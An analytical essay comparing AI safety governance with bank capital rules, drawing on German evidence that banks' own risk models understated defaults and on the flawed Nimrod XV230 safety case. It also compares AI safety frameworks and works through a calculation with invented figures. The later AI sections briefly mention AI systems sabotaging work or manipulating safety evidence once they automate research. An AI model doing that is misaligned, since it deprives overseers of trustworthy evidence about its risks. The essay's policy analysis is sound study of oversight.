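The Basel Committee's international standards for bank regulation require banks to fund part of their lending with capital. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Without such rules, banks tend to hold too little capital because deposit insurance and possible bailouts shift some of the cost of failure to other people.

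Under the first Basel agreement, of 1988, regulators sorted assets into a few broad groups and gave each a fixed risk weight. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, kept fixed weights as the standardised approach but let banks apply to use their own models instead, under the internal ratings-based approach.

Suppose a bank lends €10 million to a company that has no credit rating and offers no collateral. Under the standardised approach, the loan's risk weight is 100 per cent, so the bank needs capital worth 8 per cent of the full amount, or €800,000.

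Under the internal approach, the bank estimates how likely the company is to default within a year. If its estimate is 0.38 per cent, the regulator's formula gives a risk weight of 65 per cent, so the bank needs only about €520,000 of capital. If the true probability is 0.54 per cent, the weight should have been 76 per cent and the capital about €610,000, so the bank is about €90,000 short on this loan.

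Fixed risk weights work much like fixed safeguards for each capability level, and a bank's model serves the same purpose as a developer's own risk argument. But unlike most AI developers, a bank must get a supervisor's approval for its model in advance, and it has no say in the formula that converts its estimate into a capital requirement.

### Why regulators accepted banks' own models

Fixed weights are crude. If every company loan has the same weight, a bank needs as much capital to lend to a solid manufacturer as to a struggling one, but the struggling one pays more interest. The rule therefore rewards the bank for choosing the riskier borrower among those with the same weight.

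The problem is worse when regulators set the weight for a whole class of assets too low. The economist Viral Acharya argued that low weights led banks to buy so many mortgage-backed securities that these securities endangered the whole financial system. An error in a fixed table pushes every bank that uses it in the same direction.

Banks' own models can distinguish between borrowers. In German data, the formula required an average of €1.90 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending for the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, and €13.50 for the quarter they rated riskiest. Banks also know their customers better than a regulator does. Coglianese and Lazer make the same argument for letting firms write their own plans.

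Before German supervisors approved a model, the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Supervisors then examined the models one portfolio at a time, and banks had to check them every year against actual defaults. Of 1,603 German banks in one large sample, only 45, mostly the biggest, applied.

### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied corporate loans that those 45 banks made between 2008 and 2012. Because supervisors approved the models gradually, the same bank could have some loans under its own model and others still under fixed weights. The bank had to report an estimated probability of default for both, but a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed only for loans under its own model.

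| Average across the loans | Bank's own model sets the capital | Fixed weights set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual defaults within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks were slightly too pessimistic about loans where the estimates didn't affect capital, but too optimistic in every year of the study about loans where they did. The period began with a recession, when models based on earlier data would predict too few defaults, but the difference between the two groups of loans continued through the recovery.

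The borrowers in the two groups might have differed, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of the banks at once, where one bank used its own model for the loan and the other used fixed weights. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default in the next year. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than the ones that didn't.

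Banks underestimated risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. The capital formula is steepest for very safe borrowers, so slightly lowering an already low risk estimate reduces the requirement a lot.

| Bank's estimate of default risk | Actual defaults compared with predicted | Capital per €100 lent, from the bank's estimate | Capital per €100 lent, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
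| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76 per cent more. About €24 billion of that was for the loans they had rated safest. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year.

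### How the models got past the supervisors

The banks underestimated defaults mainly on new loans. Among loans under the banks' own models, estimates fell short of actual defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before it. Estimates for existing customers hardly changed when a supervisor approved a model and the portfolio moved to the new system, and a sudden drop there would have been easy to notice.

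Models also rely on judgements that are hard to check, such as how well a company is managed. A loan officer with doubts about a borrower had less reason to record them once doing so raised the bank's capital requirement. A model could therefore pass an honest examination and then become less accurate because people used it differently. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

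It is less clear whether the banks did this deliberately. They charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the real risk. But the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments on a small part of the sample, and lenders don't set prices by default risk alone. Competition could also explain the pattern innocently. When several banks compete for a customer, the one whose model gives the lowest risk estimate may offer the best terms and win the loan, so banks end up with the loans whose risk their models are most likely to have underestimated. The researchers could not rule this out and do not accuse the banks of fraud. Either way, the banks had too little capital for the risks they took.

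The banks' approved models underestimated the overall level of risk, but their ranking of borrowers was still informative, and they were slightly better than the models awaiting approval at predicting which borrowers would default. The reform may also have had benefits that the study did not try to weigh against its drawbacks, since banks that adopted the internal approach increased their lending by about 9 per cent compared with those that didn't.

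Behn and colleagues cite three papers that confirm their findings in different settings, including one by Plosser and Santos for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on banks' incentives and the quality of their models. The European Central Bank's 2013 review of 25 German banks is also consistent with those findings. The ECB made the banks set aside about €3 billion more for losses on company loans. The increases tended to be larger at banks that used their own models for more of their lending, though the correlation was modest, at 0.33.

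Supervisors missed the pattern even though they had the power to reject a model, a power nobody outside Anthropic has over its Risk Reports. They examined hundreds of models one at a time, often with too few defaults in each to establish a bias, and they couldn't see the interest rates. The researchers had five years of data from all the banks.

### A limit that doesn't depend on finding the error

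In the Basel III reforms of 2017, regulators kept internal models but set stricter minimum values for estimated default probabilities and introduced an output floor. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, from the trade publication Risk.net, explains that a bank's own models cannot reduce its capital requirement below 72.5 per cent of what the revised standardised approach would require. The floor applies to the bank's total requirement, not to each loan. If a bank made only loans like the €10 million one, and the fixed weight stayed at 100 per cent, it would need at least €580,000 in capital for each.

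The floor limits the damage from a model that underestimates risk, even if no supervisor finds the mistake, but it loses some of the precision regulators wanted. A bank with very safe loans may have to hold more capital than they need. Once it is at the floor, it can replace them with somewhat riskier loans of the same fixed weight without holding more capital. The floor's protection also depends on how well the fixed weights reflect actual risk.

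The Basel Committee (2025) reported in October that the floor was in effect in around 80 per cent of its 27 member jurisdictions. Many of them are phasing it in, and some large financial centres are moving more slowly or taking a different approach.

| Jurisdiction | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | The floor is in force with transitional relief, and officials are considering changes |
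| United Kingdom | Final rules published in January; they start on 1 January 2027, with the full floor by 2030 |
| United States | New capital proposals in March, without the floor |

The British dates come from two papers by the think tank Eurofi, *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) and its 2025 predecessor. US regulators withdrew a 2023 proposal when they issued the new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, pointed out that the new proposals set no deadline. A floor matters only to the extent that banks may use their own models, so the lack of one does not by itself make the American rules weaker.

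The American rejection does make the floor harder to defend in Europe. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, wrote that it left the EU with difficult decisions. By November, Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, was comparing options for changing the floor. Of these, making the transitional relief permanent would reduce requirements the most by 2033. Governments can weaken a simple number like the floor even though it is easy to check. Anthropic cited similar concerns about competitors when it dropped its broader commitment to pause.

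### The safety case for Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling, ran back along the fuselage and reached a very hot air duct in a part of the aircraft where the crew could not fight a fire.

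The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The design flaws dated from about 1969, when the manufacturers fitted the duct, about 1979, when they extended the system, and about 1989, when they added permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. But from 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft, so somebody had to look for this kind of hazard. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod produced the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

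The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* compares what they wrote with the real aircraft.

| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the affected area | The area had no such system |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
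| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 one a fortnight |

Most of these were factual errors that a mechanic or crew member could have corrected. But nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. The only readily accessible complete copy was on one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

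The false statement about fire protection was especially harmful because it gave readers a reason to stop worrying about fire. A missing safeguard damages an AI developer's safety argument in the same way, as the 11-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did.

### How three organisations let it through

BAE Systems handed over its part of the work in 2004 with 40 per cent of the hazards still marked "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was both. Haddon-Cave's executive summary (*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*) found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved, and gave the impression that it had finished the job.

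The ministry's team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it didn't. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project, with too little supervision. The team later classified the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

QinetiQ was supposed to provide the independent check, but it sent a poorly briefed employee to the crucial meeting, asked no intelligent questions and approved BAE's work without reading any of the company's reports. Three organisations had now agreed on paper that the aircraft was safe, but each had relied on work that another hadn't done properly.

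Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He traced much of the failure to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The writers thought they were recording something they already knew, so they had little reason to look for evidence against it.

An independent reviewer therefore helps only if it reads the argument and is willing to reject it. METR found faults in Anthropic's February 2026 report but could not make the company act on them. QinetiQ had a formal role in approving the Nimrod work but barely examined it.

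### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, restated his recommendations for a nuclear industry audience. He called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them rather than go back to a list of fixed measures. But he wanted the ministry to replace the long documents that consultants produced with short "Risk Cases", a name meant to remind people to manage risk rather than assume safety.

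For each type of aircraft, the regulator would own a single Risk Case and a single register of risks, and would keep both up to date throughout the aircraft's life. The regulator and the armed services would write the Risk Case themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. It would have to be concise, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger.

Haddon-Cave also criticised audits that checked only whether people had followed a process. A former railway inspector had told an earlier inquiry into a rail crash that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in military safety cases.

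Frontier AI developers already follow part of this advice, since their own staff usually write their risk arguments. But Haddon-Cave wanted aircrews involved partly because they had the greatest personal interest in the aircraft being safe. An AI developer's employees know the model well, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm work elsewhere, and the company makes money by releasing the model. Writing the analysis in-house avoids relying on ignorant consultants, but the conflict of interest remains. Haddon-Cave proposed to address that conflict by giving the regulator ownership of the document, which no AI law does.

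The armed forces adopted only part of his advice. The Military Aviation Authority still uses the name "safety case" and defines it as a compelling argument that a system is safe. It admits that military safety cases have too often been collections of evidence with no clear argument connecting them. Its guidance now includes Haddon-Cave's criticisms, but that doesn't guarantee that people will write better safety cases.

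### How far either case applies to AI

The banking evidence is strong because defaults are common. The loans under banks' own models produced about 6,000 defaults in five years, enough to measure a bias of less than one percentage point. Catastrophes from AI would be far rarer. If a developer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it was really 1 in 100, the chance of ten years without one would be 90 per cent, compared with 99 per cent under the developer's estimate. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence of the tenfold error.

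This could make AI developers' estimates worse than the banks', because the banks' bias was largest where supervisors were least likely to notice it. But the incentives also differ. A bank could calculate how much capital it saved on each loan by reporting a slightly lower number, while an AI developer usually has no such formula, and a catastrophe could destroy the company. The German figures are good evidence that self-assessment can become biased even under close supervision, but they can't be used to estimate how biased an AI developer's assessment is.

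Nimrod is much weaker evidence about how often safety cases fail. It is a single example, and people studied it because it ended in disaster. Nobody counts the accidents that a good safety case prevented. Nimrod also doesn't show that fixed rules would have worked better, since the dangerous design had been in service for decades before the ministry required a safety case. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have found the hazard and saved the aircraft.

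The aircraft was also old, with a known design and years of records on fuel leaks. An engineer could open the bay and see that it had no fire protection. Nobody can find every dangerous ability in an AI model by inspecting its weights, and developers replace their models within months. Developers can't yet point to 30 years of safe operation, though a long run of releases without a disaster could encourage the same complacency.

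Some parts of an AI safety argument can be checked against outcomes, much as a bank's estimates of loan defaults can. One is Anthropic's 2025 forecast of how often a universal jailbreak would be publicly available. Someone with a reliable record of jailbreaks could compare the forecast with what happened, as Behn and colleagues did with defaults. An accurate forecast would make the company's other claims about jailbreaks more credible, but it would be much weaker evidence of how many people could use a jailbreak to build a weapon.

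## What the cases share, with a worked calculation

Frontier AI has no equivalent of a bank's records of loan defaults, so nobody can yet rank AI safety rules by their results, but we can still compare how the rules work.

| Regime | Trigger | Fixed in advance | What the developer argues | Who judges | In doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Capability thresholds | Attackers to stop; eleven criteria | The model is below the threshold, or the safeguards meet the criteria | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Act as though the model has crossed |
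| Anthropic, 2026 | A report every three to six months; capability thresholds | ASL-3 protections as a minimum | The benefits justify the remaining risk | The same two people; outsiders sometimes comment | The minimum stays; weak evidence about rivals means no duty to delay |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical thresholds | Some security controls; which dangers to cover | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI assumed cyber skill but not autonomy |
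| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | A recommended security level for each | A safety case for release | An unnamed "governance function" | Alert thresholds prompt an early look |
| EU AI Act and code | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Security objectives with replaceable measures; contents of the report | The risks are acceptable | The developer, then possibly the AI Office | Above the line, the developer must rebut the presumption |
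| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Ten topics to cover | Very little; it describes its approach | Nobody judges adequacy; a court can judge compliance | Whatever the developer's framework provides |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost | A way to shut the model down | The safeguards are appropriate and the risk reasonable | A court, if the state sues | The court decides |

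New York's amended law will work much like SB 53 from January 2027.

### Arguments on ladders, thresholds for arguments

None of these regimes is a pure example of either design. The US biosafety levels, on which Anthropic originally modeled its policy, come much closer to a pure ladder of fixed safeguards. Schuett and colleagues describe how laboratories at each level must meet specific containment requirements, including where to put handwashing sinks. No AI developer has requirements this specific for preventing misuse.

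On an AI ladder, the developer has to argue that its model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are good enough for a model above it. Anthropic couldn't show that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, so it argued that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI used both arguments for GPT-5.3-Codex, saying that its safeguards against misuse were adequate and that the model wasn't autonomous enough to require more.

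Regimes based on a developer's safety argument still need thresholds to decide which models they cover, and they also use them to decide how closely anyone examines the argument. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, generally requires outside review only when a model is "highly capable" and its public report is heavily redacted.

Anthropic also recommends that the industry require stronger evidence as models improve. When sabotage by an AI system first becomes plausible, Anthropic would accept a fairly simple argument that relies mostly on what the system cannot do. Once AI can automate research, it calls for "very high evidentiary standards", because AI systems may by then produce much of the evidence and be able to manipulate it. In effect, the recommendations specify how much a developer must prove at each capability level instead of which safeguards it must use. Anthropic adds that it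 may be sensible to set earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding measures attached.

The laws resemble the company policies partly because, according to Williams and Freund, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators adopted many of the companies' headings and let the companies decide most of what to write under them.

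The regimes differ more in how they treat doubt. Only Anthropic's 2025 policy required the developer to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it was unclear whether it had. The European presumption has a similar effect, but it applies to training compute, which is easier to measure than capability.

### The calculation

A simple calculation can show how much these differences matter. The figures below are all invented because nobody has reliable estimates of the real values, although Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that quantitative predictions of its safety margins might become necessary.

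Suppose developers train 1,000 models, and each has a probability *p* = 0.3 of being dangerous enough to need strict safeguards. On average, 300 models are dangerous.

On a ladder, tests miss a dangerous model with probability *m* = 0.2. That is 60 models, which get only the safeguards meant for weaker models. The calculation assumes that those don't help. The other 240 get the strict safeguards, but with probability *g* = 0.1 these do not fit the danger, which leaves another 24 models unprotected. The total is 84, so the remaining risk per model is:

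*p*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*g*] = 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.084

This is the chance that a model is dangerous and inadequately protected. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, because someone would also have to misuse the model or the model itself would have to cause serious harm. Of the 84 unprotected models, 60 are unprotected because tests missed a crossing, so the threshold's epistemic weight is 71 per cent.

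Under a single trigger, the trigger misses a dangerous model with probability *t* = 0.02, or 6 models. The developers of the other 294 each write a safety plan. A plan is inadequate with probability *q* = 0.4, and a reviewer accepts an inadequate plan with probability *a* = 0.5. If the reviewer rejects a plan, the developer fixes it before release. About 59 models get through with a bad plan, and the total is about 65:

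*p*[*t* + (1 − *t*)*qa*] = 0.3 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.065

The argument's weight is 91 per cent. This figure includes the reviewer's mistakes, because under this design a bad plan does harm only if the reviewer accepts it.

The single trigger does slightly better here, but only because of the figures chosen. If the ladder's tests missed 13 per cent of dangerous models instead of 20, the two designs would be equally safe. Changing one figure at a time is more informative than this single comparison.

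| Design and change | Unprotected dangerous models per 1,000 | Main source of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder, starting figures | 84 | Missed crossings, 71% |
| Single trigger, starting figures | 65 | Unsound arguments, 91% |
| Single trigger with no effective review (*a* = 1) | 124 | Unsound arguments, 95% |
| Single trigger that misses half the dangerous models (*t* = 0.5) | 180 | The trigger, 83% |
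| Precautionary ladder (*m* = 0.05) | 44 | Safeguards that do not fit, 66% |
| Single trigger plus a minimum standard | 35 | Unsound arguments, 83% |

Without effective review, the single trigger leaves nearly twice as many models unprotected and does clearly worse than the ladder. The two designs tie when reviewers accept about 66 per cent of bad plans. A reviewer who cannot delay a release has an *a* of 1, even if they find every fault. METR was in this position with Anthropic's reports. The true figure may be lower because a company's own staff can reject a plan, but their employer wants to release the model.

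A bad trigger does even more damage, because no reviewer sees the plans for the models it misses. If the trigger misses half the dangerous models, 150 are unprotected even when every plan for a covered model is perfect. If nobody reviews the plans either, the number of unprotected models rises to 210.

Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations. This makes a value of *t* as low as 0.02 hard to defend for SB 53, though we can't calculate *t* from it because some of those models may not be dangerous.

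Under the precautionary ladder, developers who are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold assume that it has, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. This roughly halves the risk. Most of the remaining risk comes from safeguards that do not fit the danger, so better safeguards would reduce it further than more precise tests would.

Combining a single trigger with a minimum standard leaves the fewest models unprotected. The calculation assumes that the minimum is adequate in half of the cases where the developer's safety argument fails and the reviewer misses the failure. Anthropic's ASL-3 minimum and the Basel output floor both work roughly like this.

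The effect of the minimum depends heavily on which models it covers. If the trigger misses half of the dangerous models, a minimum for covered models alone reduces the number left unprotected from 180 to 165. Applying the same minimum to every model would reduce it to 90.

### False alarms, shared errors and incentives

These figures leave out the downside of precaution because they count only dangerous models. Suppose that treating doubtful cases as crossings also raises the share of harmless models that get strict safeguards from 10 to 40 per cent. Of the 700 harmless models, 280 would then have safeguards they don't need, up from 70. Developers would apply strict safeguards to about 40 more dangerous models, but also to 210 more harmless ones, or about five for each additional dangerous model.

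That is probably a good trade for something like ASL-3, which Anthropic found it could manage. It is much harder to accept if strict safeguards mean pausing training, or providing a level of security against states that nobody can yet achieve. A single trigger also causes false alarms, since reviewers can reject sound plans and developers of harmless models have to write plans too.

The formulas also treat testing and planning as separate sources of error, although one developer usually does both. Suppose developers under the single trigger use the same tests as on the ladder, and a plan is always inadequate if the tests missed the danger. Those tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models, so missed dangers would account for half of the 40 per cent of plans that are inadequate. About 45 per cent of the risk attributed to arguments and triggers in the calculation would then come from poor testing.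 If the tests missed only 5 per cent, the number of unprotected models would fall from 65 to 48. Developers therefore need good capability tests even if no capability threshold applies to them.

Reviewers can also share the developer's mistakes. Suppose they catch 90 per cent of plans with bad reasoning but only 10 per cent of plans that rely on a false fact, such as a claim that a classifier is running when it isn't. If both faults are equally common, *a* is 0.5, as in the starting figures. If three quarters of bad plans rely on false facts, *a* rises to 0.7, and the single trigger leaves 88 models unprotected, more than the ladder's 84. A reader could see that Anthropic had surveyed only 16 employees, but couldn't see that it had left its contractors' conversations unscreened for 11 months. Inspectors with access to the systems would catch far more false facts than extra readers would.

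The design with fixed safeguards for each capability level needs a similar correction, because a required classifier gives no protection when it isn't running. But an inspector with a list of required safeguards at least knows what to check.

Incentives are harder to include because they change the figures. A developer's reluctance to find a crossing raises *m*, and its reluctance to commit to a strict plan raises *q*.

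A stricter rule can therefore leave more models unprotected. Suppose regulators strengthen the safeguards on the ladder, so that *g* falls from 0.1 to 0.05, but the extra cost makes developers more reluctant to report a crossing, and *m* rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The number of unprotected models would rise from 84 to about 100.

Fixed rules don't prevent evasion either. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which designed diesel cars that met emissions limits in tests but not in normal driving.

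### When it pays to decide in advance

The legal economist Louis Kaplow offers a different way to choose, based on the cost of working out what people should do. His *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what was reasonable after the drive.

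Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to use, because lawmakers have to find the right answer in advance. Under a standard, each person must predict what a court will decide, and the court must then work out the answer for each case. A rule is therefore better when many similar cases will arise, and a standard when cases are rare or very different from each other. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

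Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator spends $20 million working out a rule for which safeguards a class of models needs, and that the rule saves developers and reviewers $1 million per model. The rule recovers its cost after 20 models. If new attacks make it useless after 10, judging each model separately would have been cheaper. A rule for AI therefore has to stay useful long enough to cover the number of models needed to recover its cost.

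Kaplow's argument fits the European code quite well. Signatories can use much the same security measures for years, so it makes sense to list them once. Defences against jailbreaks change too quickly for a fixed list to save as much work.

The argument applies less well when courts decide what a standard requires only after someone has acted. Deciding afterward works for driving because courts see many cases and most bad driving does limited harm. After an AI catastrophe, a ruling on what "reasonable" meant would come too late to prevent the harm. Someone would have to judge the developer's plan before the model's release, as a regulator would under the proposed MONITOR Act.

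Kaplow's comparison also assumes that somebody eventually works out what the law requires. Under SB 53, nobody has to work out what counts as adequate safeguards. The law takes little work to administer because it leaves out the judgement that a standard depends on.

In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when somebody supplies the detail. People often confuse the two when they compare these designs for governing AI. Anthropic published its ASL-3 deployment standard before it built Opus 4, but decided only in 2025 that "robust" meant putting "significant obstacles" in an attacker's way. In Kaplow's terms, that part of the ladder was a standard rather than a rule, because its content came later, and the company being judged supplied it. A Risk Report can be very detailed, but Anthropic also writes it after it has the model.

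By contrast, SB 53's compute limit is a rule with hardly any detail. California could add detail, for example by counting the compute behind distilled models, and it would still be a rule. The EU combines a simple rule with a standard, because the Commission can designate models that the compute limit misses.

### Starting with principles

The result of Kaplow's comparison can change as people learn more. This fits the advice of Schuett and colleagues to start with principles and move towards rules. They applied that advice to nine safety practices in 2024, and later events provide some test of it for five of those practices.

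| Practice | How specific they thought a requirement should be | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on models | Quite specific, because the useful categories are clear and companies have reasons to withhold information | The European code asks for at least five random samples from each test; SB 53 asks for summaries |
| Security | In the middle, drawing on national security expertise | The European code lists measures that developers can replace |
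| Capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them | Abstract, because experts disagree about what is adequate | Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research three times between February and July 2026 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Abstract, because testing was still "more art than science" | Anthropic's models did too well on most autonomy tests for the tests to tell them apart |
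| Preventing misuse | Abstract on methods; standards bodies could set a goal, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks | Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ASL-3 ones |

Their advice on thresholds and tests has held up well, because a law that copied Anthropic's 2024 thresholds or tests would now be badly out of date.

They also argued that the details of a requirement that change often should be written by whoever can update them most easily. California did the opposite with its compute limit, which only the legislature can change.

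Schuett and colleagues recommended combining principles with close oversight and urgently building expertise in government. They thought developers might have to submit safety cases before release, and that some regulators might work permanently in the companies' offices. California and New York provided for much less oversight. In the calculation, their laws correspond to the single trigger with *a* close to 1, which performs worse than the ladder. Because the laws leave out so much of the recommended oversight, their results would not be a fair test of the full proposal.

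Their assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write rules is open to doubt, because a regulator that doesn't know enough to specify good safeguards may not recognise a bad safety case. Schuett and colleagues reply that judging is much easier than specifying, and that regulators can ask independent experts for help. METR's work partly supports them. It found the weaknesses in Anthropic's February argument without having to design a better policy, but later, with much wider access, it still could not determine whether the company had crossed its threshold.

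Rules have not always become more specific with experience. American nuclear regulators started with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s. By then the requirements had clearly failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island, and people also considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the US military developed the technology first, whereas AI regulators know less than the industry. Bank regulators went from fixed weights to banks' own models, then added a floor based on fixed weights.

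Anthropic has also moved from specific commitments towards general ones, although it hopes that its recommendations for the industry will become "increasingly specific over time". Anthropic couldn't measure its sixfold safety buffer, which supports the case for starting with principles. But immature science doesn't explain every change, such as Anthropic's decision to exclude insiders with access to the weights from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. A company that wants more freedom can always say that good practice is still developing, and often only that company has the evidence to show otherwise.

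Schuett and colleagues write that more rules would be favoured if effective measures exist and policymakers can describe them, if people outside the companies can also improve safety methods, and if legal certainty matters a great deal. They did not think these conditions held in 2024. By late 2026, policymakers could clearly describe at least one measure, a duty to keep bioweapon classifiers running on all traffic and to report any gap within days. No similar rule is ready for automated AI research.
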